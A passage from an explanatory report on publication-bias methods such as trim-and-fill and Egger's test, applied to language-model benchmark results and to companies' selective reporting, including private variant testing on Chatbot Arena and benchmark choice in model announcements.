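In *Performance of the trim and fill method*, Peters, Sutton and colleagues (2007) simulated collections of studies with and without publication bias and with different amounts of heterogeneity. They compared several versions of trim-and-fill with an ordinary meta-analysis and with using only the largest or most precise study. When heterogeneity was large and no studies were missing, trim-and-fill could underestimate a real positive effect. When there was publication bias, it could give less biased estimates than an ordinary meta-analysis. Using only the largest or most precise study seemed reasonable under publication bias, but was quite biased when the studies also differed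 in their true effects.

Trim-and-fill improves the estimate if studies are missing but can make it worse if they are not, and a reviewer cannot tell which is the case from a lopsided funnel plot.

Later work also found problems with heterogeneity. In *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020), trim-and-fill left more bias when the real differences between studies were larger. *A regression-based method for detecting publication bias in multivariate meta-analysis* (2020) examined trim-and-fill as a test for missing studies. When heterogeneity was large, the test gave fewer false alarms than intended but had almost no ability to detect real suppression. The paper suggests outliers are the reason. Heterogeneity can therefore hide missing studies, and it can also make studies seem to be missing when none are.

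Duval herself later acknowledged this limit in *Generalization of trim and fill for application in meta-regression*, where she and Weinhandl write that the original method is suitable only when all the studies share one true effect. Ten models of different ability clearly don't meet that condition.

In *Correcting for Publication Bias in the Presence of Covariates*, Duval and Weinhandl (2011) tested a version of trim-and-fill for effects that vary with a known characteristic of the studies. They found that it reduced the bias substantially but not completely. Their software could handle only one characteristic. For language models, a reviewer might use the release date, but models released in the same month can still differ a great deal.

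### Results withheld for lack of significance

Trim-and-fill assumes that the studies with the lowest results are missing, whether or not those results are statistically significant. Duval and Tweedie knew that other researchers thought studies went missing because their results were not significant. They argued that the same studies would usually be missing under either assumption, except for large studies with non-significant results, which they thought would probably be published anyway.

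In *p-Curve and Effect Size*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014) tested trim-and-fill on simulated studies with 10 to 70 participants, keeping only statistically significant results in the predicted direction. When the true effect was zero, the remaining studies showed an average effect of 0.72 standard deviations. After trim-and-fill, the estimate was still at least 0.65.

In a further simulation, again with a true effect of zero, Simonsohn and colleagues started with 500 significant studies and added up to 500 non-significant ones. The trim-and-fill estimate fell as they added studies, but the ordinary average fell at much the same rate, so the estimate improved because there was less bias to correct.

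The six invented evaluations in the discussion of Egger's test show how this happens. The new model's advantages were all just large enough to be significant: 2.0 and 2.4 percentage points with a standard error of 1, 4.0 and 4.8 with a standard error of 2, and 8.0 and 9.6 with a standard error of 4. Their weighted average was 2.9 points. R0 and L0 both estimate that three evaluations are missing. Trimming the three largest advantages moves the centre to 2.4 points, and filling leaves it there. The weights of the six original and three added evaluations add up to 3, so the standard error of the average is 1/√3, or 0.58 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 3.5 points, so the new model still looks clearly better.

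If the two models were equally good, the correct estimate of the difference between them would be zero. Chance would produce a significant advantage for the new model in about 2.5% of evaluations, so it would take about 240 attempts on average to collect six. Trim-and-fill cannot estimate anywhere near that many missing studies. R0 can never exceed n − 1, where n is the number of published studies, and L0 can never be much more than n/2. The two largest evaluations also stay in the trimmed collection and dominate its average, although they too were published only because they were significant. Egger's regression line, by contrast, reaches zero at perfect precision in this example.

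Simonsohn and colleagues first blamed trim-and-fill's poor results on its wrong assumption about which studies go missing. For the Data Colada post, they ran new simulations in which only the smallest effects went unpublished, as the method assumes. Trim-and-fill still corrected too little unless few studies were missing. They advise researchers to stop using it and stop treating meta-analyses that relied on it as corrected for publication bias. They invited Duval to comment, but she did not respond to the criticism.

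Simonsohn and colleagues were promoting a rival method, the p-curve, but other evidence supports them. Moreno and colleagues simulated 5,000 meta-analyses, each with 5 to 30 trials, for each of 240 scenarios. In some scenarios a trial's chance of publication depended on its p-value, and in others the trials with the most unfavourable effects were missing. Under severe bias of either kind, trim-and-fill left a substantial error in the average, and its confidence intervals missed the true effect too often. Several regression methods related to Egger's test did better overall. However, the simulated trials varied widely in size, which Moreno and colleagues note favours regression.

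*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that influential simulation studies, including those of Peters and Moreno, covered only some of the available methods and seldom used the same simulated conditions as one another, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons. More recently, Almalik compared trim-and-fill with four other methods for differences between averages and found that a selection model and a method that builds on Egger's regression had the least bias.

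### Use as a sensitivity analysis

The main defence of trim-and-fill is that its inventors, Duval and Tweedie, intended it mainly for "sensitivity analyses rather than actually finding the values of missing studies". A sensitivity analysis shows how much a conclusion would change under a different assumption, in this case that a certain number of extreme results are missing. Peters and colleagues recommend using the method only in this way, and metafor's manual warns against treating the adjusted average as more valid than the original.

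Duval and Tweedie applied the method to the 19 studies of teachers' expectations and pupils' IQ scores that Simmonds later examined. The estimators R0, L0 and Q0 gave 2, 3 and 6 missing studies, respectively. Adding three studies reduced the average effect from 0.089 to 0.027 standard deviations, so a few unpublished studies could account for most of the apparent effect. This doesn't establish that three studies were missing, because Simmonds showed that chance could easily have produced the lopsided plot.

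Treating trim-and-fill as a sensitivity analysis answers the complaint about false corrections fairly well, since a reviewer can report the adjusted figure without believing that the added studies exist. It answers the complaint about undercorrection less well, because readers naturally take a small change as a sign that the conclusion is safe. Duval and Tweedie encouraged this reading when they wrote that the method gives good indications of which meta-analyses are free of publication bias. They also described the adjusted average as approximately correct, which is a stronger claim than a sensitivity analysis requires.

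In the six-evaluation example, trim-and-fill lowered the average advantage only from 2.9 to 2.4 points, although the true advantage could have been zero. A small change like this provides little reassurance when a company may have withheld most of its evaluations, though a large change is a good reason to look harder for unpublished results.

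## Why error rates and fixed benchmarks distort the plot

The first of the five conditions is that a study's precision must not depend on its result. Error rates don't meet this condition because the formula for their standard error contains the error rate.

### Opposite slopes on two scales

If each wrong answer scores 1 and each right answer scores 0, a model's error rate is its average score over n questions. When the model has a probability p of getting a question wrong, the variance of one score is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the error rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p(1 − p) grows with p up to 50%, if two models have error rates of at most 50% and answer the same number of questions, the worse one has the larger standard error.

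Medical reviewers often convert proportions to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no lower or upper limit. A small change in p changes the log odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the standard error by this factor gives

SE of the log odds = 1 / √(np(1 − p))

Now p(1 − p) is in the denominator, so the worse model has the smaller standard error. This is because one extra mistake raises the odds by about a quarter for a model with 4 mistakes, but by only about a twentieth for one with 20.

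Suppose three models answer the same 200 questions:

| Wrong answers | Error rate | Standard error | Log odds | Standard error of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0099 | −3.89 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0154 | −2.94 | 0.324 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.0212 | −2.20 | 0.236 |

Switching from the ordinary scale to the log-odds scale turns the most precise result into the least precise. On the ordinary scale, the high error rates are at the bottom of the funnel plot, as if small studies with low error rates were missing. The log-odds scale puts the low error rates there instead, so small studies with high error rates seem to be missing. No result is missing in either case, but a reviewer who suspects companies of hiding bad results would be looking for the second pattern.

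The scale also moves the centre of the plot. The three models made 34 mistakes in 600 answers, an error rate of 5.7%. An inverse-variance average of their error rates is lower, at 3.8%, because the best model gets the most weight. The same average on the log-odds scale, converted back to an error rate, is 6.7%. Trim-and-fill would start by measuring distances from one of these centres.

Chance alone can produce the same effect. Two models with a true error rate of 5% might make 6 and 14 mistakes on 200 questions. Their standard errors would be 1.2 and 1.8 percentage points on the ordinary scale, and 0.41 and 0.28 on the log-odds scale. A model that makes no mistakes has a standard error of zero on the ordinary scale, which would give it infinite weight, and its log odds are undefined. Analysts usually add half a mistake to avoid this, so a perfect score's position on the plot depends on that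 convention.

### Plotting against the number of questions

Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues (2014), in *In meta-analyses of proportion studies ...*, simulated collections of proportions with no publication bias. When the proportions were extreme, conventional plots of the log odds against 1/SE were still asymmetrical, but plots of the log odds against study size were not. They then made both kinds of plot for published death rates after abdominal aortic surgery, and again found that the conventional plot could look asymmetrical without evidence of publication bias. They suggest using study size when proportions are extreme. Like deaths after this surgery, mistakes by a strong language model are rare, so the advice should also apply to its error rates.

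Study size works better because chance variation in the results does not affect it. The same remedy helps with standardised mean differences, whose standard errors also depend on the result. In one set of simulations in *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments*, each collection had 300 small studies, with none missing. Egger's test found asymmetry in every collection when it used the standard error, but in only 4.3% when it used 1/√n, where n is the number of subjects. After the researchers removed most of the non-significant studies, the test using 1/√n detected the bias in 72% of collections.

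Some reviewers know of the problem but do not fully avoid it. *The Incidence of Contrast-Induced Nephropathy and the Need of Dialysis*, a medical meta-analysis, replaced the conventional funnel plot with another graph because extreme proportions can distort it. The reviewers still calculated log odds with their usual standard errors and ran Egger's test.

Another option is the arcsine scale, which Rücker's test uses for two-group trials. It replaces p with arcsin(√p). This transformation multiplies small changes in p by 1/(2√(p(1 − p))), so p cancels out of the standard error, leaving 1/(2√n). All three models in the table then have a standard error of 0.035.

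Units on the arcsine scale have no everyday meaning, and a difference of 0.1 can correspond to a rise from 2% to 5.7% or from 40% to 50%. Averaging on this scale and converting back to a percentage gives 5.2% for the three models instead of 5.7%. The standard error is also only approximately constant, and the approximation is poor when a model makes very few mistakes.

### One benchmark has one size

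Both remedies make precision depend only on the number of questions. But every model answers the same questions on a fixed benchmark, so all the results have the same precision, and the 2011 rule against testing studies of similar precision applies.

If the reviewer keeps the ordinary standard error instead, the points spread out vertically, but they all lie on the curve √(p(1 − p)/n). The ten models in the trim-and-fill example had error rates from 8% to 34%. On a benchmark of 200 questions, their standard errors would range from 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Egger's regression would give an intercept of 16.7 on the error-rate scale and −16.1 on the log-odds scale, both with p-values below one in a million. The test would therefore indicate strong asymmetry in opposite directions on the two scales, even though every result was public.

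Standard errors measured on one benchmark can be even more alike than the simple formula predicts. In Epoch AI's own tests on GPQA Diamond, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points. Qwen 3, at 70.7%, and Mistral Large, at 51.3%, both had a standard error of 2.7 points, where the formula would give 3.2 and 3.6. Epoch's figures are probably lower because it averages repeated runs, which removes some of the chance error.

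Precision can still vary on a single benchmark if some evaluators use only a sample of its questions. Otherwise, a reviewer who wants studies of different sizes has to combine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Standard error at a 10% error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 5.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 198 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 500 | 1.3 |
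| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 4,326 | 0.46 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | about 14,000 | 0.25 |

The MMLU figure covers only the main test set. Wolfe explains in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* that the whole benchmark has about 16,000 questions, but these include 1,500 for validation and a few worked examples for each subject.

The standard errors now differ by a factor of more than 20, which would be enough for a funnel plot. But the benchmarks test different abilities, and their difficulty may well be related to their size. Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that leading tests of AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and describes a trend towards smaller, harder tests. Suppose a model fails 40% of 100 hard tasks and 10% of 10,000 easy questions. The standard errors are 4.9 and 0.3 points, so on a line through the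 two results, the error rate rises by 6.5 points for each extra point of standard error. The small test has the higher error rate because it is harder. If a company withheld its worst results on small tests, this slope could partly or wholly hide the gap those results would have filled.

A reviewer could remove much of this problem by plotting the difference between two models' error rates on the same benchmark, as in the invented example of six evaluations. A hard benchmark raises both error rates, so it affects the difference less. Wang found that across many pairs of models with similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference was about √(p(1 − p)/n), the same as for one model alone, so a reviewer can use that formula as an approximation. Treating the two results as independent would make the estimate about 1.4 times as large.

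Plotting differences between models' error rates does not completely remove the influence of benchmark difficulty. No model can beat a competitor with a 5% error rate by more than 5 points, but a lead of 15 points is possible on a harder benchmark. If the harder benchmarks are also smaller, large leads will again cluster at the bottom of the plot.

### What published standard errors cover

Many evaluations do not report standard errors, so a reviewer cannot always take them from the original reports instead of using a formula. The standard errors that are reported often measure different things. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, surveyed ten benchmarks. SWE-bench and Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, reported scores without intervals. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena gave intervals that accounted for the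 choice of questions. None of the ten separately measured variation due to prompt wording.

Several others counted only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. OpenAI uses a method of this kind in its system cards and warns that it can make confidence intervals too narrow. The effect can be large, as it was for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing computer commands. On its public ranking, the intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences in the software that runs the agent, they overlapped for all 16.

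A standard error that covers only repeated runs is legitimate if the reader cares about the benchmark's particular questions. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) compares uncertainty about accuracy on those fixed questions with uncertainty about accuracy on similar questions in general, for 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not in their estimated accuracy on similar ones. The usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for accuracy on the fixed questions but valid for accuracy on similar questions in general.

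*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a review of how researchers test language models that select papers for systematic reviews, takes this argument further. It found seven papers that reported variances or confidence intervals. But it argues that sampling error is meaningless when a model has classified every abstract in a review, because those abstracts are the whole population. Intervals are still useful for judging whether one model is generally better than another.

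The results in a funnel plot should all use the same definition of standard error. Otherwise a result may be near the top because its standard error covers only variation between reruns, while an equally large evaluation is lower down because its standard error also covers the choice of questions. A reviewer can avoid this by calculating every standard error from p and n, but that brings back the link between precision and result.

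The formula also exaggerates the precision of large benchmarks. Adding questions reduces the uncertainty about the choice of questions, but not the effect of a particular prompt or scoring method. Messing found MMLU accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3% with four suitable prompts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the effect of the surrounding software on individual models had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Suppose such choices add an error of 2 points to every result. At a 10% error rate, the standard error on AIME 2025 rises only from 5.5 to 5.8 points, while on MMLU it rises from 0.25 to 2.0. The formula alone gives the MMLU result 467 times as much weight as the AIME result, but including the extra error reduces this to about eight times.

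### Results that are not independent

The second condition is that the results are independent. Language-model results often aren't, in part because different models are tested on the same questions. If the 30 problems on AIME 2025 happen to suit language models, all the error rates on that benchmark will be lower than they would have been on another 30 problems.

The average of ten results from one benchmark, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, contains about as much information as the average of 1.8 independent results (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). If a funnel plot contains only that benchmark, the shared error shifts all ten points sideways and leaves the plot's shape unchanged. In a plot that combines benchmarks, the shared error shifts a cluster of points at one level of precision, which can create or hide a slope.

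Related models add to the dependence. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and suggested this is because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Two versions of one company's model are probably even more alike. Ecologists have a similar problem with closely related species, as Nakagawa, Lagisz and colleagues explain in *Methods for testing publication bias in ecological and evolutionary meta-analyses*.

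Results from the same report are also likely to share prompts, software and scoring rules. If a company uses a lenient scoring method throughout, all its error rates will be too low, whatever the size of the benchmarks. Academic papers have the same problem when one team tests 20 models with one prompt.

Repeated runs of the same benchmark show the distortion most clearly. Wang divides the variance of a result into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the second part. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and each part accounts for half the variance. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points for one run and 1.0 for the average of five. A reviewer who entered the five runs as separate studies would get a combined standard error of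 0.6, which is too small because the runs share the same questions.

Studies by different teams can also use overlapping datasets. *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, a meta-analysis of AI systems used in diagnosis, found no significant asymmetry among 26 studies (p = 0.504). When the reviewers restricted the analysis to 21 studies with independent datasets, smaller studies reported significantly better performance (p < 0.001). Removing overlap can therefore change whether a test finds asymmetry, although here it also changed which studies were in the plot.

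### Versions of Egger's test for related results

A multilevel version of Egger's test allows for related results by adding two terms to the regression. Fernández-Castilla, Declercq and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Selection Bias in Meta-Analyses with Multiple Outcomes*, use a model that we can write as

y = b + a × SE + u + v + e

where u is a deviation shared by all the results from one study, v is a real deviation specific to one result, and e is chance error. As before, a measures the asymmetry. The shared term prevents a study with many results from counting as many independent studies.

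The simulated collections contained 15, 30 or 70 studies with three results each, measured as standardised mean differences. The multilevel test gave false alarms in about 37% of complete collections on average, although the intended rate was 10%. The rate was close to 12% when the true effect was zero and 67% when it was large. This suggests that the main cause was the link between the result and its standard error, which a multilevel model does not remove. A version of the test based on sample size kept false alarms near the intended rate but detected real selection only 11% of the time on average, probably in part because the simulated studies did not vary greatly in size.

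Cluster-robust tests fit the usual line but calculate the uncertainty of its slope from the variation between whole studies, so they don't require an estimate of how strongly the results within a study are related. Rodgers and Pustejovsky (2020), in *Evaluating meta-analytic methods to detect selective reporting*, found that ignoring this dependence produced too many false alarms in every test they tried. For regression tests, the cluster-robust method solved this problem, as did the simpler methods of averaging the results within each study and picking one result per study.

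None of these methods had much power unless selection was strong. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Meta-Analytic Methods to Detect Outcome Reporting Bias* (2019), the regression tests had adequate power only when selection was strong, the true effect was moderate and there was little heterogeneity. The cluster-robust test was no more powerful than simple averaging. Averaging worked less well for trim-and-fill, which still gave too many false alarms when the true effect exceeded 0.2 standard deviations.

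Nakagawa and colleagues also propose a multilevel regression that includes study characteristics to account for some of the heterogeneity. They conclude that no existing method is ideal and that more simulations are needed to examine how complicated data structures affect error rates.

In the usual multilevel model, each result belongs to one study, but a language-model result belongs to both a report and a benchmark. These groupings overlap because each report covers several benchmarks and each benchmark appears in many reports. A regression can include separate terms for both, but the cluster-robust method needs a fair number of independent groups, and only a limited number of companies develop leading models.

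Differences in difficulty between benchmarks also complicate the test. A reviewer could adjust for them by giving each benchmark its own baseline in the regression. But if every model answers all the questions, each benchmark has only one size, so the baselines also absorb all the variation in the number of questions. Without separate baselines, the test has to compare large benchmarks with small ones, and the number of benchmarks limits the evidence. A hundred models tested on the five benchmarks in the table would provide 500 error rates but only five different sizes.

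## How companies choose results, and whether the choice depends on test size

The third condition is that researchers withhold or distort unfavourable results more when studies are small. Medical researchers usually assume this, but a company evaluating its own model is in a different position. Large medical trials can take years of work at dozens of hospitals, while running a model on 14,000 questions takes computing time, and the company can keep that result private as easily as one from 30 questions. Its choices may still produce a slope in the funnel plot, depending on what it is choosing between.

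### Choosing variants and choosing benchmarks

Suppose a company tests ten variants of a model on a benchmark and reports only the best result. All ten have a true error rate of 10%, so their results differ only by chance. If the results are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest error rate is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the true value. The reported error rate is about 8 percentage points too low on a benchmark of 30 questions, 2 points too low on 500 questions and 0.4 points too low on 14,000. The normal approximation is rough for 30 questions, because an error rate can't fall below zero. An exact calculation gives 7.4 points, and there is a 35% chance that at least one of the ten variants makes no mistakes.

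This creates a small-study effect. If nothing else varied between benchmarks, Egger's regression would show the error rate falling by about 1.54 points for each extra point of standard error. Correlation between the variants' results makes the gain smaller. If that correlation is similar on every benchmark, the gain shrinks by the same proportion on each, so the slope becomes shallower but does not disappear.

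Now suppose the company has only one model. It runs the model on many benchmarks and publishes only the 25% of results with the largest advantage over rivals. The model's real advantage varies by subject, with a standard deviation of 5 points across benchmarks. If the advantages are normally distributed, the top 25% average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the published advantages average about 6.4 points more than the full set. Each published figure could still be exactly right for its own benchmark. The increase is the same at any test size, and therefore at the top and bottom of the funnel plot, so Egger's test would detect almost no asymmetry.

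A test for publication bias would have something to detect only because a company sees measured advantages, which include chance error. The table shows the average overstatement, in percentage points, for each way of choosing results. The last column assumes that the company picks the best quarter of the benchmarks of each size, and that an advantage has the same standard error as a single error rate of 10%.

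| Questions | Best of ten variants | Best quarter of benchmarks, by real advantage | Best quarter of benchmarks, by measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| 198 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 14,000 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Chance adds 3 points on the smallest test but only half a point on a test of 198 questions. Without tests as small as AIME 2025, a reviewer would see an almost flat line.

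Trim-and-fill does little better. If the company chooses benchmarks by real advantage, even the least impressive one it publishes is about 3.4 points above the average of the full set. The adjusted average equals the centre of the published results that remain after trimming, so, apart from chance error, it would still be at least that much too favourable.

Real differences can also hide the effect of choosing among variants. Suppose a reviewer has five benchmarks with 198 questions each and five with 14,000 each. Choosing the best of ten variants creates a 2.9-point gap between the two groups. If the real advantages vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, that variation alone gives the gap a standard error of 3.2 points, so a test for publication bias would usually miss it. If the smaller benchmarks had 30 questions each, the gap would be about 8 points and much easier to detect.

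### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena. Users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. These scores depend on a sample of votes, much as an error rate depends on a sample of questions.

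In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a random sample of contests from January to March 2025 and looked for unreleased models under cover names. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate ranking for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. A provider could test many variants and release one, and the others' scores stayed private.

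Singh and colleagues first estimated the advantage by simulating variants of differing quality, and found that the best score rose with the number of variants. The paper reports the size of this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary and about 50 points for 20 in its main text. The researchers then tested real models from Cohere, where most of them worked. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

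LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the advantage. It says the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points, and the gain disappeared as new votes came in. LMArena also says that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. It denies favouring large companies, saying that any provider may submit as many variants as its capacity allows and that its policy has been public since March 2024.

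*Feedback on Figure 7*, an accompanying technical note, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. It argues that if one variant really is better, part of a benchmark's purpose is to help the developer find it.

The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck are fairly compatible. The intervals for the identical copies extend roughly 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable, as LMArena says. But a provider that can choose among variants benefits from this noise. With the same standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5 points, as expected with several times as many votes.

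The gain from luck is therefore a small-study effect, and on Chatbot Arena it fades because users keep voting after the release. A fixed benchmark such as AIME 2025 gets no new questions, so nothing in the benchmark itself will later correct a lucky score that a company publishes.

In its first public response, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases, so a provider can't simply report its highest score from testing. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found this disappointing. A company could still submit dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished, which also hides how often its attempts fail. LMArena later said that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had been cast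 after the release. The new votes help correct a score that was high by chance, but the other scores remain private. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider can test at once.

LMArena also argues that any sizeable gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model. An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They trained versions of one model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and compared them with a Llama model on 500 questions taken from the site. Their model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70% Arena data, while its accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that an AI judge decided these comparisons on a fixed set of questions, so they don't show what would happen in the live ranking. This is a fair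 objection to the size of the gain, but the contrast with MMLU still suggests that a model can improve on one kind of test without improving generally. Such a gain would remain however many votes were collected, and would leave no slope in a funnel plot.

### Which benchmarks appear in announcements

Choosing among benchmarks is harder to document because a company doesn't have to disclose which tests it ran. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) read the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and listed every benchmark they found. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

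Few of these benchmarks allow comparisons across companies, because 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, the tenth most common in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and more than half of those 36 dated from 2025.

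This is good evidence of selective emphasis. *GardenBench* (2026) describes it as conventional for developers to run a new model on specialised benchmarks and use the results to show its strengths, which lets them keep weaker results to themselves. But Baack and colleagues could not observe what companies withheld. They left out technical reports, model cards (similar to system cards) and research papers to study how companies present models to the public. A benchmark absent from an announcement may have its own page in the system card. For example, none of the 231 benchmarks measures safety or bias, but developers usually put such results in model cards, so a reviewer who read only announcements would wrongly count them as missing.

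In 27 of the 139 releases, the announcement named no benchmark. That looks more like publication bias in the strict sense, but it doesn't necessarily mean the results were bad, because the 139 include base models (models before the final stages of training) that an announcement only mentioned.

The rankings do contain a clue about test size. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by popularity, using both the number of developers and the number of releases. Five of the top ten have appeared in this report's size comparison, and their order there is exactly the order of their size:

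| Benchmark | Questions | Popularity rank |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 7 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 8 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 10 |

Companies therefore don't generally leave small tests out of their announcements, probably because the small tests here are also hard and fairly new. This doesn't settle whether condition 3 holds, since a company could still omit AIME 2025 whenever its model did badly. But readers expect to see AIME 2025 and would notice if it were missing, which isn't true of the 89 benchmarks that appeared only once. Whether a company reports a benchmark probably depends more on how well known it is than on its size.

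*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of selective reporting or of tuning to particular tests. It combined scores from many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's general ability, then compared estimates from two groups of benchmarks released since 2024. At least one of eight leading developers had published a score on each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, and none had on the ten in the second. Estimated ability was only 0.12 units higher on the first group, on a scale where the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37.

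This counts against a large general distortion, but the comparison could easily miss the kind of selection that matters here, in which a company reports a test for its good models and drops it for its bad ones. One published score from one developer put a benchmark in the first group for every model, so dropping the bad scores would not change the grouping. With only 19 benchmarks, a moderate effect could also fail to reach significance.

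### Attempts, test items and rivals

Companies also choose how to run a benchmark and whom to compare themselves with. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that someone presenting a new model can pick the benchmarks and the competitors, and score those competitors alongside the new model. Some companies now publish notes explaining such choices. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which accompanied a model released in April 2026, is unusually detailed.

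Companies choose how many attempts a model gets at each question. Meta counted a question on ZeroBench, a set of 100 difficult questions about images, as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. It allowed two attempts at the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Meta says the ZeroBench ranking and the ARC-AGI-2 competition use the same rules. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each question and its attempts are independent, it solves 67% within five attempts, and its error rate falls from 80% to 33%. The fall is the same on 100 questions as on 10,000, so it does not create a slope in the funnel plot.

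Averaging several attempts, by contrast, reduces noise without favouring high scores. Meta averaged four runs on GPQA Diamond and 15 on SWE-bench Verified. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a similar note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the company averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variance. Averaging on smaller benchmarks weakens the effect that funnel-plot tests are meant to detect. If ten variants were equally good at every question, their results would differ only because of variation between runs, and averaging 15 runs of each would divide the gain from choosing the best variant by almost four.

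A company can also use more computing time on each answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions, Meta reported 58% accuracy for Muse Spark in a mode that generates, refines and combines several solutions. According to *Life After Llama*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in the model's ordinary thinking mode. Chance can't explain the difference, since the standard error on 2,500 questions is about 1 point. Both figures may well be correct for the modes they measure.

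Companies sometimes change or select the test items. Meta repaired the tests for five of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For three of them, even the benchmark's own solutions failed, and Google had made the same corrections. The other two needed internet access that Meta's systems did not provide. These repairs can raise accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. On ARC-AGI-2, Meta used the 120 public puzzles, while Google quoted results on a semi-private set from the organisers' ranking, so the two companies' scores are based on different sets of questions. Independent testers also drop items. Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

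The setup of the surrounding software can affect a score far more than repairing a few test items. In a blog post on rankings, Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the test were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

According to its note, Meta generally reported the higher of a rival model's published score and Meta's own measurement, a rule that works against Meta. For coding and agent tests, it used the rivals' published scores where they existed and ran its own tests only where they did not. Meta warns that its software might not bring out the best in other companies' models. It also left out Grok 4.2's result on a test of locating items on a screen. The table shows only a gap there, but the note explains that Meta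 suspected that the model used a different coordinate system and that the score would be unfair.

A company can also leave the strongest competing models out of its comparisons. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, it did not say how the model compared with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Muse Spark 1.1 was behind their flagship models on one public coding ranking. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company was focusing on strong models at very low cost, which could be a reason to compare Muse Spark 1.1 with cheaper models instead.

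Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September 2026. Each company combined its own results with figures from rivals' announcements or public rankings, so the same model could have very different scores in different tables. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, it scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's.

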